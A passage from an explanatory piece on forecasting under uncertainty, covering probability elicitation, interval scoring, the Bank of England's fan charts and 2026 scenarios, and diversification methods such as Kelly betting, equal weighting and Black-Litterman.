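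Even so, a move towards flexible plans is the effect most useful to a company, because it can reduce the loss from a wrong forecast even if nobody becomes less confident. It is also a likely response from people who have just seen an investment do well in one future and badly in another. The evidence that experts change their minds about particular investments is somewhat stronger, since it comes from two workshops and the changes matched the scenarios. The experts' reasons may also change, but Phadnis and colleagues did not record them and recommended that later studies should.

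The evidence that scenarios widen people's ranges is weaker, and applies mainly to people who write their own scenarios about decisions they know well. People given two ready-made scenarios have often stayed just as confident or become more so. The electricity company deciding how many power stations to build would therefore do better to have its managers write the scenarios and compare options that include building in stages. They should start before settling on a plan, because the transport experts who were already certain were the least likely to change their minds.

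## Stating probabilities, and combining them with scenarios

Scenarios can show a manager a future she had overlooked, but not how likely it is. For that she needs probabilities, but the ranges people give are usually too narrow. A company can improve these ranges by changing how it asks for them, using its record of past errors and scoring the answers. It can also assign weights to its scenarios, as economists at central banks have begun to do.

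### Asking about every outcome

A person asked for an 80% range may start from a best guess and move outwards until the range feels wide enough, without considering more distant outcomes. In this kind of question, the questioner fixes a probability and the expert names the matching value. *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* lists it as one of three main ways to question an expert. The questioner can also do the reverse, dividing all the possible values into bins and asking for the probability of each.

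*A Simple Remedy for Overprecision in Judgment* (Haran, Moore and Morewedge, 2010) reports three experiments in which people who gave a probability for every bin were less overprecise than people who named a range themselves.

Suppose the sales staff in the factory example had filled in this form:

| Sales per day | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 5% |
| 10 to 20 | 20% |
| 20 to 30 | 35% |
| 30 to 40 | 30% |
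| 40 to 50 | 8% |
| Over 50 | 2% |

To get an 80% range, the company cuts off 10% of the probability at each end. The lowest bin holds 5%, so the other 5% comes from the next bin. That bin holds 20%, so the range starts a quarter of the way through it, at 12.5 units. The top two bins together hold 10%, so the range ends where they begin, at 40. When the staff gave their original range of 23 to 35, they did not have to think about sales of 12.

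Asking people to assign probabilities to bins doesn't eliminate overprecision. The economists in the Survey of Professional Forecasters do this every quarter, and they are still overconfident about growth more than a year and a half ahead. But they were much less overconfident than the finance chiefs, who name the ends of a range. Vanguard's clients also used bins, and their probabilities came close to the historical frequencies. These groups differ in other ways, so the form of the question may explain only part of the gap.

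The choice of bins also affects the answers. If a form splits low sales into five bins and high sales into one, staff will probably give low sales more probability than they otherwise would. Practice may change the answers too. In *Comparison of Elicitation Approaches in Early Stage HTA Applied on Artificial Thymus*, experts judged a proposed medical treatment with bins and then with a second method. They answered faster and with more certainty as the questions went on, perhaps because they were learning the task or becoming overconfident. Because they always used the bins first, the study can't show which method was better.

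### Using the record of past errors

A company can also base its ranges on its past forecast errors instead of on how sure its staff feel. Suppose a sales department looks up its last 20 forecasts and divides actual sales by forecast sales for each. It sets aside the two lowest results and the two highest, and the other 16, which are 80% of the total, run from 60% to 125% of the forecast. If the department now forecasts 29 units a day, its 80% range should be about 17 to 36 units.

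Ranges taken directly from past data can be better than ranges based on people's judgement, even when those people have the same data. In Brown's 1973 study, which covered only 14 quantities, a range from the lowest to the highest past figure would have been better than the ranges people gave, and it required no expertise.

The hard part is choosing the reference class, the set of past cases to count. A planner who counts only finished projects leaves out the ones that failed, such as those of the curriculum teams that gave up. Twenty sales forecasts may cover only one recession, or none, and a range built from them can't extend beyond the worst case on record. Going further back adds cases, but they are less like the present one.

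### Correcting a forecaster who won't learn

Feedback helps, but usually not enough. Alpert and Raiffa's students still missed far too often after seeing their results, and the finance chiefs barely widened their ranges after a miss. Chang, Chen and colleagues found in *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (2016) that less than an hour of training made people's probabilities for world events 6% to 11% more accurate in a four-year tournament. They didn't test ranges, so a sales department might gain more or less.

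If staff don't widen their own ranges, the company can do it for them. On a bell curve, a range that contains the outcome half the time extends 0.67 standard deviations either side of the centre, while an 80% range extends 1.28. A department whose "80%" ranges contain the outcome only half the time should therefore make them about 1.9 times as wide.

The finance chiefs' hit rate was 36.3% in the first decade of the survey, so their multiplier would be about 2.7. That would widen their average range from 14.5 points to about 39, close to the 42 points in the historical record. The company doesn't have to persuade anyone to feel less sure, but it needs a long enough record to know the hit rate, and staff who learn that their ranges will be widened may start giving narrower ones.

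### Combining several people's ranges

Suppose three managers forecast daily sales, and their 80% ranges are 16 to 24, 25 to 33 and 34 to 42. If the company averages the lower ends and the upper ends, it gets 25 to 33. This range is as narrow as each manager's, even though the managers disagree.

The company can instead average the probabilities. It treats each manager's forecast as a bell curve and gives each curve a weight of one third, and the combined 80% range is then about 18 to 40. It is wider because the mixture includes the disagreement:

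*variance of the mixture = average of the managers' variances + variance of their central forecasts*

Here the first term is about 10 and the second is 54, so most of the uncertainty comes from the differences between the managers, which none of them had included.

Averaging probabilities doesn't help if everyone makes the same mistake. The finance chiefs surveyed in early 2008 all missed the crash, and their ranges were so similar that averaging their probabilities would have produced a range nearly as narrow. Averaging can also make ranges too wide if each manager is already well calibrated, because each range already allows for that manager's errors and averaging adds the disagreement between managers.

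### A score that rewards honest ranges

A good score has to discourage both enormous ranges and tiny ones. The interval score does this by charging for both width and misses. For a range that should miss a share *α* of the time:

*score = width + (2 ÷ α) × distance by which the outcome misses the range*

Lower scores are better. An 80% range should miss 20% of the time, so *α* is 0.2. Each point by which the outcome falls outside the range adds 10 to the score.

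The table compares three forecasts of next year's stock-market return. The first, −2% to 12%, is close to the finance chiefs' average range. The second, −12% to 28%, is close to the historical record. The third is far too wide. The last column gives the average score if returns follow a bell curve with a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 17.1%.

| Range | Score if the return is 5% | Score if it is −10% | Average score |
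|---|---|---|---|
| −2% to 12% | 14 | 94 | 92 |
| −12% to 28% | 40 | 40 | 61 |
| −60% to 70% | 130 | 130 | 130 |

When the return is −10%, it misses the first range by 8 points, so the score is 14 + 10 × 8 = 94.

The score rewards honest ranges. Suppose a forecaster is deciding whether to raise the top of her range by one point. The extra width is certain to add 1 to her penalty, but it reduces the penalty by 10 if the return turns out to be higher still. Raising the top therefore improves her expected score as long as she thinks the chance of that is above 10%. The same reasoning applies at the bottom, so her best range leaves out exactly 10% at each end, which is an honest 80% range. She also can't improve her score by giving nine enormous ranges and one that is sure to miss, because the width is penalized every time.

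One year's score is weak evidence of forecasting skill, however. The narrow range scores better than the historical one whenever the return is between −4.6% and 14.6%, which happens in about 43% of years on these assumptions. A manager who promoted whoever scored best last year would often promote the most overconfident forecaster. The score also depends on the units, so a company shouldn't use it to compare a forecaster of share prices with a forecaster of inflation.

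### Fan charts and the Bernanke review

The Bank of England has published probability ranges for UK inflation since 1996. Its fan charts show a forecast as shaded bands that widen the further ahead it looks. According to its November *Monetary Policy Report* (2026), outcomes should fall in the darkest band 30% of the time and somewhere in the fan 90% of the time. The chart doesn't show how far outside the fan the other 10% might fall.

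The Bank sets the width of the fan from its own past errors, much as the sales department does. It counts errors since 2004 but leaves out the pandemic, which it regards as exceptional. Excluding it stops one episode from dominating the range, but also means the range makes no allowance for another shock of that size.

In 2024 Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting. His recommendations included retiring the fan chart, using more scenarios, and putting less emphasis on the central forecast, which is the path the Bank treats as its main projection (Aikman and Barwell, *Reactions to the Bernanke Review from Bank of England watchers*, 2026). He found fan charts difficult to interpret and explain (Adrian, Giannone and colleagues, *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy*, 2026). He also advised staff to draw attention to significant forecast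 errors and their sources (quoted in Bank of England, *Forecast Evaluation Report*, 2026).

Good arguments support his advice on scenarios. When a war breaks out, a range based on past errors stays the same until the war has produced new errors. Some central banks therefore use statistical models in which the range widens when financial markets come under strain. But as Adrian and colleagues point out, such a model can show that the risk of a recession has risen, but not why.

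The Bank's inflation forecasts failed badly in 2022, mostly because of a few inputs. Energy prices after Russia's invasion of Ukraine and other global factors explain much of the largest error. A wider fan chart would have shown that inflation might be far from the forecast. A scenario with very high gas prices would also have shown policymakers what to watch and allowed them to plan their response.

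### Three scenarios and no central forecast

In spring 2026 a conflict in the Middle East pushed up energy prices, and the Bank of England couldn't tell how long it would last. The Bank's April *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) set out three scenarios and did not call any of them central. The scenarios differed in energy prices and in "second-round effects", the further rises in wages and prices that occur when workers and companies respond to inflation.

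| | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak oil price, per barrel | $108 | $108 | $130 |
| Oil price in mid-2029 | $72 | $81 | $92 |
| Second-round effects | None | Modest | Strong |
| Peak inflation | 3.6% | 3.7% | 6.2% |
| Inflation in mid-2027 | 2.9% | 3.2% | 5.6% |
| Inflation in mid-2029 | 1.7% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The scenarios helped the Bank see which uncertainties affected its decision. Under simple policy rules, interest rates would have to be much higher in Scenario C than financial markets expected. *Making scenarios add up*, an article by Bank staff (Brignone, Goel and colleagues, 2026), adds that scenarios make room for different views on the committee while keeping its debates focused on how the economy works.

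Alan Taylor, a member of that committee, objected to leaving out the central forecast. In his June speech *Central reservations*, Taylor (2026) argued that scenarios can't supply a probability distribution. Someone who reads that inflation might peak at 3.6%, 3.7% or 6.2% doesn't know whether the chance of 6.2% is one in three or one in fifty. He added that the uncertainty remains even if the Bank removes the fan chart.

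Taylor's second argument was that scenarios still depend on a central forecast. To write an "adverse" scenario, staff need to know what it is worse than, and by how much. If the central forecast is wrong, the mistake carries over into every scenario built from it. Households and companies also want to know the most likely path, and if the Bank doesn't give one, others will.

The Bank had left its usual central forecast out of a report only once before in recent memory, in May 2020, when it published a single "illustrative scenario" for the pandemic. Taylor thinks that scenario was still a central forecast in practice, because it was the only one and was the committee's best guess. In April 2026, the committee did not agree on any of the three scenarios as its best guess.

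He also noticed that energy prices and second-round effects both increase from scenario A to scenario C, so a reader can't tell how much each one contributes. Taylor's speech included a grid of nine scenarios, combining three energy paths with three strengths of second-round effects. In the first year, inflation depended mainly on energy prices. Differences in second-round effects showed up mostly in the second and third years, so it would be hard to tell from the first year's inflation figures which kind of scenario the country was in.

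Taylor still wanted to use scenarios. He suggested keeping a library of them ready for new risks, as the European Central Bank does, and giving the public some guidance on their probabilities. He also repeated a warning from Charles Goodhart, a former committee member, that when there is an odd number of scenarios, people may wrongly take the middle one as the central case. Shell had the same problem with its sets of three.

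A central forecast can mislead too, as Taylor acknowledged. The Bank's errors between February 2025 and February 2026 were persistently one-sided, partly because of the interest-rate path it fed into its models. In February 2026 it forecast inflation of 2.0% for April, but the actual figure was 2.8%, and energy accounted for almost all of the difference. Taylor took these errors as a reason to improve the central forecast, but they are also a reason not to rely on it alone.

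### The central forecast returns

The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for July brought back a central projection, which it described as a baseline that most of the committee found reasonable, and added a "milder" and an "adverse" scenario. The November report again had a central projection, with "weaker demand" and "adverse inflation" scenarios. Both reports included fan charts, so by the end of 2026 the Bank had followed Bernanke's advice on scenarios but had not retired the fan chart.

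The table gives each report's figures for inflation about a year ahead:

| Report | Lower scenario | Central | Higher scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| April, for mid-2027 | 2.9% (A) | None (B was 3.2%) | 5.6% (C) |
| July, for the third quarter of 2027 | 2.4% | 2.6% | 4.1% |
| November, for the end of 2027 | 3.6% | 4.0% | 5.5% |

The central projection for inflation at the end of 2027 nearly doubled from July's 2.1% in just over three months, as energy prices rose again. By November it was about as high as July's adverse scenario. The November projection also put inflation in mid-2027 at 4.9%, much closer to April's Scenario C than to A or B. Inflation may still turn out differently from these forecasts. But a company that had looked beyond July's central figure and tested its plans against the adverse scenario would already have known what to do when the outlook worsened, instead of having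 to start again.

In July the committee thought that inflation was more likely to be well above its central projection than well below it, but the fan charts failed to show this. The committee used to be able to tilt the fan to show such a judgement. It no longer does so, and the fan's width comes only from past errors. Readers had to learn about the greater danger of high inflation from the text and the scenarios.

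### Giving scenarios weights

The Bank used scenario synthesis to help choose its July projections, a method from *Scenario Synthesis and Macroeconomic Risk* (Adrian, Giannone and colleagues, 2025). The method compares a set of scenarios with a reference distribution, a full set of probabilities from another source such as a survey, a statistical model or market prices. It then finds the weights that make the combined scenarios match the reference as closely as possible.

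Most scenarios are single paths, so the first step is to turn each one into a probability distribution. Adrian and colleagues start with the distribution around the central forecast and change it as little as they can to fit the scenario. Suppose the central forecast gives a 20% chance that growth will be below 1%, and a scenario has growth of 1%. They scale up the probabilities below 1% until they total 50%, and scale down the rest to total 50% as well. Because the method starts from a central forecast, it supports Taylor's point that scenarios depend on one.

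The second step is to mix the distributions, as with the three sales managers. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ are the scenarios' distributions and the weights *w* add up to one, the mixture is:

*f = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃*

The third step is to choose the weights. Imagine that someone tosses a coin to decide whether to draw a number from the mixture or from the reference, and an observer who knows both distributions has to judge which one it came from. The better they match, the more often she will be wrong. Adrian and colleagues choose the weights that maximise the average probability she gives to the wrong answer. This is 50% if the two are identical, and lower otherwise. (They also add a small penalty that keeps any weight from falling to exactly zero.)

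A simplified example uses three bins for inflation and three invented scenarios:

| | Below 3% | 3% to 5% | Above 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low scenario | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Middle scenario | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| High scenario | 0% | 20% | 80% |

If a survey of companies gives these bins probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%, weighting the low, middle and high scenarios at 25%, 50% and 25% reproduces those probabilities exactly. For the top bin, the middle scenario contributes 10 percentage points (50% of 20%) and the high scenario contributes 20 (25% of 80%), for a total of 30%.

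Without the high scenario, the chance of inflation above 5% cannot exceed 20%, whatever the weights. The best match puts about 15% on the low scenario and 85% on the middle one, which gives a 17% chance of inflation above 5%, compared with 30% in the survey. Yet the observer's error is 48.6%, close to the 50% that a perfect match would give. The overall match can therefore be good despite a large gap at one end, so it is safer to check each part of the distribution separately.

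Adrian and colleagues tested the method on scenarios that Federal Reserve staff had written in December 2007, just before a severe recession. The staff's central forecast for 2008 growth was 1.3%, and their worst scenario, a credit crunch, had growth of −0.4%. The reference, from a model at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, gave a 10% chance of growth below −1.7%. The match was fairly poor, at 43%, because no scenario covered the worst outcomes. The match for December 2018 was 48%.

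To catch such gaps, they add an artificial "backstop" scenario with a very wide spread. A large weight on the backstop is a warning that the real scenarios have left something out. The weight was 27% for 2007 and 8% for 2018. The method doesn't identify the missing scenario, so staff would still have had to imagine a banking collapse.

### What the Bank found

Brignone and colleagues applied the method to the April scenarios. Their reference for inflation a year ahead was the Decision Maker Panel, a survey that asks British companies for probabilities. Nearly two thirds of the weight went to Scenario B, one third to Scenario C and almost none to Scenario A.

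With all three scenarios, the mixture covered 99% of the risks in each part of the reference they checked. They explain that an inflation figure drawn at random from that part would look consistent with the mixture 99 times out of 100. Without Scenario C, the most extreme of the three, coverage fell to between 87% and 89%. That scenario was therefore worth including, even though a committee might have been tempted to drop it as far-fetched.

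The 99% measures how well the scenarios match what companies believed, not the chance that inflation will follow one of them. It also excludes the top and bottom tenths of the distribution, where the tail risks are, because the three parts that Brignone and colleagues checked stop at the 10th and 90th percentiles.

A low weight also doesn't make a scenario implausible. Scenarios A and B had similar inflation a year ahead, 2.9% and 3.2%, so B may have included many of the same outcomes as A. Adrian and colleagues warn that when two scenarios are very alike, a tiny change in the data can move the weight from one to the other. The Bank evidently did not treat the weights as final, because July's milder scenario covered similar risks to Scenario A.

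### Why the reference matters

The weights describe the reference as much as the scenarios. The three invented scenarios above would receive very different weights if the reference came from somewhere else:

| Reference | Below 3% | 3% to 5% | Above 5% | Weights (low, middle, high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 30% | 40% | 30% | 25%, 50%, 25% |
| Worried traders | 10% | 40% | 50% | 0%, 50%, 50% |
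| Overconfident panel | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0%, 100%, 0% |

The last row is the most troubling, because if the people who supply the reference are overconfident, the extreme scenarios get no weight and the middle one seems to cover everything. A company that used the finance chiefs' narrow ranges as its reference would conclude that it didn't need a scenario for a crash. Before calculating any weights, the company should check the reference's hit rate and widen the ranges if necessary.

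Real references also differ. For the December 2007 scenarios, Adrian and colleagues found that different references led to sharply different weights. When Brignone and colleagues repeated their exercise for interest rates, using option prices as the reference, Scenario C's weight rose to two fifths. The mixture covered 94% of the upper part of the distribution with Scenario C, but only 41% without it. Option prices can make the outcomes investors fear look more likely than investors think they are, because investors will pay extra for protection against them.

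Taylor described Scenario C as extreme because staff had set its energy prices at about the 95th percentile of what option prices implied. The scenario can still have a weight of one third, because the weight reflects how much of the companies' whole distribution for inflation resembles Scenario C, and inflation could be high for reasons other than energy prices.

Scenario synthesis only partly answers Taylor's first objection. It gives the scenarios a probability distribution, but the probabilities come from an outside reference, and planners have to decide which one to trust. They can make that choice less arbitrary by trying several references and checking whether their decision changes. If the electricity company would build in stages under all of them, it doesn't need to know which is right.

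The mixture can also have more than one peak, which a single range would hide. In the interest-rate exercise, it had a taller peak for Scenarios A and B and a smaller one, at higher interest rates, for Scenario C. A borrower who planned for the average, which lay between the peaks, would have prepared for a rate less likely than those at either peak.

Even with good weights, a decision-maker still has to judge which risks need an early response. Brignone and colleagues note that a central bank may need to act early against some risks, such as a self-reinforcing rise in wages and prices, but can wait to see whether others materialise. A scenario with a small weight may therefore deserve a response now if waiting would make it much harder to deal with.

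## Diversification across possible futures

After a company has weighted its scenarios, it still has to decide how much money to put behind each one. Diversification limits the damage from a wrong forecast because some of the money does well, or at least survives, in futures the forecaster thought unlikely. It works only if the investments pay off in different futures, and having many investments is little evidence that they do.

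### Staking something on every outcome

The Kelly criterion for a single bet extends to cases with several possible outcomes, only one of which can happen. *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956) describes a gambler who divides all his money among the outcomes and reinvests whatever he gets back. His wealth grows fastest in the long run if the share he bets on each outcome equals its probability.

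Suppose three futures have true chances of 50%, 30% and 20%, and a bet on any of them returns three times the stake if that future arrives and nothing if it doesn't. The table shows how each way of dividing the money affects a gambler's wealth.

| Stakes | First future arrives | Second arrives | Third arrives | Typical growth per round | $100 after five, three and two arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
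| 50/30/20 | × 1.5 | × 0.9 | × 0.6 | +7% | $199 |
| Equal thirds | × 1 | × 1 | × 1 | 0% | $100 |
| 90/8/2 | × 2.7 | × 0.24 | × 0.06 | −39% | $0.71 |
| 100/0/0 | × 3 | × 0 | × 0 | Ruin | $0 |

The third gambler picked the right favourite and was only too sure of it. *Phase transitions in optimal strategies for betting* (2020) gives the general formula for the cost of such a mistake. If the true probabilities are *p* and a gambler stakes according to beliefs *q*, the growth lost per round is:

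*sum over all outcomes of p × ln(p ÷ q)*

For beliefs of 90/8/2, the three terms are −0.29, 0.40 and 0.46, which add up to 0.56. Each round therefore leaves the gambler with *e*^−0.56, or 57%, of what correct beliefs would have left, a loss of about 43%. The two positive terms come from the futures he nearly dismissed. An equal split loses only 0.07, or about 7% a round. If *q* is zero for a future that can happen, the loss is infinite, because the gambler loses everything the first time that future occurs.

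Kelly was struck that his gambler "ignores the posted odds in placing his bets". Growth depends on the logarithm of the stake times the payout, which equals the logarithm of the stake plus the logarithm of the payout. The payout term is the same however the gambler divides his money, so the best division depends only on his probabilities.

This holds only if the bookmaker takes no cut. The gambler can then get the same effect as holding money back by spreading it so that he receives the same amount whatever happens, as the equal split does here. The result also assumes that he can divide his money as finely as he likes and bet over many independent rounds. Few businesses are in this position. Nobody sells an electricity company a claim that pays three dollars if demand from data centres collapses, and the company may build power stations only once a decade. The company can still check whether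 any future it considers possible would leave it with nothing.

### Why counting holdings misleads

An investor with shares in twenty companies may have made only one or two separate bets. Suppose she splits her money equally among *N* holdings that are all equally volatile. Let *r* be the average correlation between pairs of them, which is 0 if their returns are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. Compared with a single holding, the variance of her portfolio is:

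*1/N + (1 − 1/N) × r*

The first term shrinks as she adds holdings, but the second approaches *r*. The table gives the portfolio's volatility (the square root of the variance) as a percentage of a single holding's.

| Number of holdings | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71% | 77% | 87% | 95% |
| 5 | 45% | 60% | 77% | 92% |
| 20 | 22% | 49% | 72% | 90% |
| 100 | 10% | 46% | 71% | 90% |

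Two unrelated holdings are less volatile together than a hundred with a correlation of 0.8. Twenty holdings with a correlation of 0.2 reduce volatility as much as about four unrelated ones, but twenty with a correlation of 0.8 are only slightly less volatile than a single holding.

Real correlations are often high enough to limit the benefit of diversification. Fischer Black and Robert Litterman of Goldman Sachs tabulated correlations for seven countries using data from 1975 to 1991 (*Global Asset Allocation With Equities, Bonds, and Currencies*, 1991). The average correlation between two countries' share markets was about 0.45. If the markets had been equally volatile, an equal split among all seven would have had about 73% of the volatility of one. American and Canadian shares had a correlation of 0.74, so on the same assumption an equal split between them would have removed only about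 7% of the volatility. The correlation between American shares and American government bonds was 0.32.

Low past correlations can also mislead, because they may come from years when the common cause had no effect. Long-Term Capital Management's positions looked varied until the crisis of 1998. A stock index fund can have a similar weakness if a few large companies in one industry make up much of its value.

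Scenarios can help investors check how diversified they are without relying on past returns. An investor might own an electric carmaker, a battery factory, a lithium mine and a charging network, each in a different country. If she considers a future where drivers keep buying petrol cars, she will see that all four would lose money. Adding a company that sells parts for petrol engines would protect her better than adding twenty more lithium mines.

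### Betting a fraction of the full amount

Many gamblers and investors stake only part of what the Kelly criterion recommends, often half. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, showed that this is equivalent to doubting one's own forecast. Staking a fraction *λ* of the full amount is exactly the same as staking the full amount on a blended belief:

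*blended belief = λ × own probability + (1 − λ) × market's probability*

The market's probability is the one at which the bet would break even on average, such as 50% for a bet at even odds. Someone who thinks such a bet has a 70% chance of winning would normally stake 40% of their wealth. Half of that is 20%, the stake for someone who thinks the chance is 60%. If the chance really is 60%, repeatedly staking 40% loses money slowly, while staking 20% makes wealth grow as fast as possible.

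With several outcomes, the gain can be much larger. The gambler who believed 90/8/2 could blend those figures half and half with the one-third chances implied by the payouts, which gives about 62%, 21% and 18%. His shortfall compared with correct beliefs would drop from 43% a round to 3%, which is smaller than the shortfall from the equal split. If the true chances were 90/8/2, however, the blend would typically grow his money by 65% a round instead of 106%.

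Beygelzimer and colleagues suggest setting the fraction *λ* to *t* ÷ (*t* + *t*′), where *t* is the number of observations behind the person's belief and *t*′ is the number behind the market's. Someone with 20 observations against the market's 60 would then stake a quarter of the full amount. An overconfident person will probably overrate their own evidence and choose too large a fraction, so their past hit rate is a safer guide.

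In *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, Ziemba (2016) reports a simulation of full and half stakes. Each run started with $1,000 and had 700 bets that returned $1.14 per dollar on average.

| Result of 1,000 runs | Full stake | Half stake |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest final wealth | $18 | $145 |
| Median final wealth | $17,269 | $8,043 |
| Runs that failed to make a profit | 130 | 46 |
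| Runs that ended above $100,000 | 166 | 1 |

These simulated gamblers knew the true odds, so the table shows only how half stakes protect against bad luck. Half stakes should help more when the odds are uncertain. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) tested several ways of betting on forecasts made by large language models. Returns from the full Kelly stake varied particularly widely, because the rule treats every disagreement with the market as a real advantage. *Kelly betting on horse races with uncertainty in probability estimates* (Metel, 2017) compared several betting methods, and the one that earned the most allowed for errors in the probabilities and staked much less than the standard rule. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) describes an automated trader for prediction markets that uses a quarter of the full stake because its probabilities are estimates.

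### Splitting the money equally

An even simpler way to deal with uncertainty is to ignore forecasts and put the same amount into each of *N* investments. Around the fourth century, Rabbi Issac bar Aha advised people to keep a third of their wealth in land, a third in merchandise and a third on hand.

An alternative to equal weighting is optimisation, in which an investor estimates each asset's average return, volatility and correlations and calculates the best mix. A small error in the estimates can produce a very large bet. In a draft called *1/N* (2006), DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal imagined two assets that both have a true average return of 8% a year, a volatility of 20% and a correlation of 0.99. The best mix is half of each. If the investor estimates the first asset's return at 9%, the calculated mix has 635% of her money in it and −535% in the other, which means borrowing the second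 asset and selling it to pay for more of the first. Because the two assets move almost identically, the extra 1% she wrongly expects looks almost free of risk.

The published version, *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009), compared equal weighting with 14 optimising models on seven datasets. None consistently beat equal weighting on any of three measures, including return per unit of risk. According to the draft, the standard model would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data before it could be expected to outperform equal weighting with 25 assets, and more than 6,000 months with 50. Investors typically use five or ten years of data.

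Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark*, repeated the comparison with data up to 2023. Again, no strategy beat equal weighting on every data set, although more strategies beat it on some. On a set of American industries, the standard model earned a monthly return of 0.06 per unit of risk, compared with 0.22 for equal weighting. On another set, made up mostly of portfolios sorted by company size and valuation, the model earned 0.42 and equal weighting earned 0.19. An investor could not have known beforehand which method would do better on her set.

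Yuan and Zhou (2023) explain part of this pattern in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*. If one common factor drives all the returns and the remaining risks cancel out across many assets, equal weighting approaches the best possible mix. With few assets and plenty of data, an investor can do better by combining equal weights with estimated ones.

Equal weighting has drawbacks too. It ignores good information as well as bad. If the true chances of the three futures were 98%, 1% and 1%, an equal split would leave a gambler with 63% less each round than bets based on those chances would. The allocation also depends on how someone divides up the options. If 15 of 20 available funds hold technology companies, an equal split puts three quarters of the money into technology. Similarly, if a planner divides a budget equally among three scenarios, splitting "low demand" into two would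 raise its share from a third to a half.

### Blending a view with the market's

Black and Litterman wanted investors to be able to use their forecasts without small differences in them having large effects on the portfolio. Their method starts with each asset's share of the world's investments and works out what returns investors would have to expect to be content with those shares. An investor with no opinions holds the market's mix, and one with opinions moves away from it by an amount that depends on how sure she is.

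The main example is an investor who thinks the American economy will be slightly weaker than the market expects. She expects share prices to rise by 2.7% over three months instead of 3.3%, and bond yields to fall by a hundredth of a percentage point instead of rising by the same amount. The table shows the share of her money that an ordinary optimiser and the blended method would each put into several assets.

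| | Market's mix | Ordinary optimiser | Blended method |
|---|---|---|---|
| American bonds | 16% | 113% | 67% |
| American shares | 30% | −31% | 3% |
| Canadian bonds | 1% | −42% | 2% |
| Japanese shares | 24% | 27% | 30% |

The ordinary optimiser recommends a large bet against Canadian bonds, although she had no opinion on them. It keeps her forecasts for all other assets the same, so any asset that usually moves with American bonds looks like a poor investment by comparison. The blended method adjusts those forecasts as well, because if American shares disappoint, Canadian shares probably will too.

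Even the blended method moved nearly all the money out of American shares, because the example gave the investor's view 100% confidence. With less confidence the method averages the view with the market's estimate. In another of their examples, the market implies that two assets will earn the same, with a variance of 4.2 around that estimate, while an investor expects the first to earn 2 points more, with a variance of 1. The weight on her view is:

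*4.2 ÷ (4.2 + 1) = 81%*

The method therefore uses a gap of 1.6 points. But if she is overprecise, and the standard deviation of her errors is really three times what she thinks, the variance should be 9, the weight on her view 32% and the gap only 0.6 points. The method protects investors who admit their doubts but does little for those who enter 100% confidence. An investor with a record of past forecasts could use her actual errors to set the variance.

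The method's performance is hard to judge. Black and Litterman ran simulations for 1981 to 1991, but pointed out that any such test also tests the opinions fed into the method. *Deconstructing Black Litterman*, a critique from a competing firm, argues that the method assumes a market in perfect balance and exactly known correlations, and that users often adjust one of its settings until the portfolio looks acceptable. The market's mix is also a poor starting point if investors as a whole are overconfident, because during a bubble the most overpriced assets make up the largest share of that mix.

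### Paying for a hedge

A hedge is an investment that someone buys mainly because it pays off when their other investments fail. It can be worth having even if it loses money on average. Kelly noticed this when he allowed for a bookmaker's cut. He wrote that making such a bet "violates the criterion of the classical gambler", who never takes a bet that loses money on average.

Suppose the chances of the three futures are still 50%, 30% and 20%, but a successful one-dollar bet now returns $2.50, $3.20 and $3.00 respectively. A bet on the second future returns 96 cents on average, but Kelly's rule is to stake 22% of one's wealth on the first future and 8% on the second, and to keep 70% in cash. Without the second bet, the best stake on the first would be 17%, and wealth would typically grow by 2.1% a round instead of 2.7%. The second bet loses a little money on average, but it makes a larger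 bet on the first future safe. The rule stakes nothing on the third future, where a bet returns 60 cents on average, so only the cash protects against that outcome.

Hedges can also protect against errors in the forecast. *Tackling estimation risk in Kelly investing using options* (Lillo, Mazzarisi and Tsaknaki, 2025) models an investor who can buy shares, bonds and put options, which pay out when a share falls below a set price. If the investor's estimates are right, the best portfolio with options grows exactly as fast as the best one without. If the estimates are wrong, either portfolio may do better, depending on the direction of the error. Since the investor doesn't know the direction, a suitable mix of the two gives protection in the long run. This is a mathematical result for a simple market with fairly priced options. Real options usually cost more than they pay back, as in the earlier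 example, where cover against a 20% fall cost $1 a year and paid an average of 55 cents.

A company may have to create its own hedge if nobody sells one. For the electricity company, cancellation fees and building in stages would both be hedges.

### When concentration makes sense

Knowledge is the best reason to hold only a few investments. The economists Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh and Laura Veldkamp argued in 2010 that investors who can choose what to study before they buy may do best to specialise and hold more of what they know about. For example, suppose an analyst can spend ten hours on one company and raise her chance of winning an even-odds bet on it from 50% to 60%, or spend one hour on each of ten companies and raise each chance to 51%. The single bet would grow her wealth by about 2% a round. The ten smaller bets would together add only about 0.2%, even if they were independent, because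 growth rises with the square of her advantage.

Even so, she should stake only 20% of her wealth on the company she knows well. If her ten hours of study raised her chance to only 51%, that stake would shrink her wealth by about 1.6% a round. The argument for specialising therefore depends on knowing how good one's information is, which overprecise people misjudge. Goetzmann and Kumar's brokerage records fit this, since a small group of investors seemed to gain from concentration while most lost.

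Professional fund managers may be better placed to concentrate on a few shares. Randolph Cohen, Christopher Polk and Bernhard Silli found that the shares managers seemed to favour most did better than the rest of their portfolios. They suggested that managers hold the other shares partly because large, varied funds are easier to sell to clients. If so, each manager could reasonably concentrate on a few companies while the client spreads her money among many managers. The client would benefit from the managers' knowledge without depending on any one of them.

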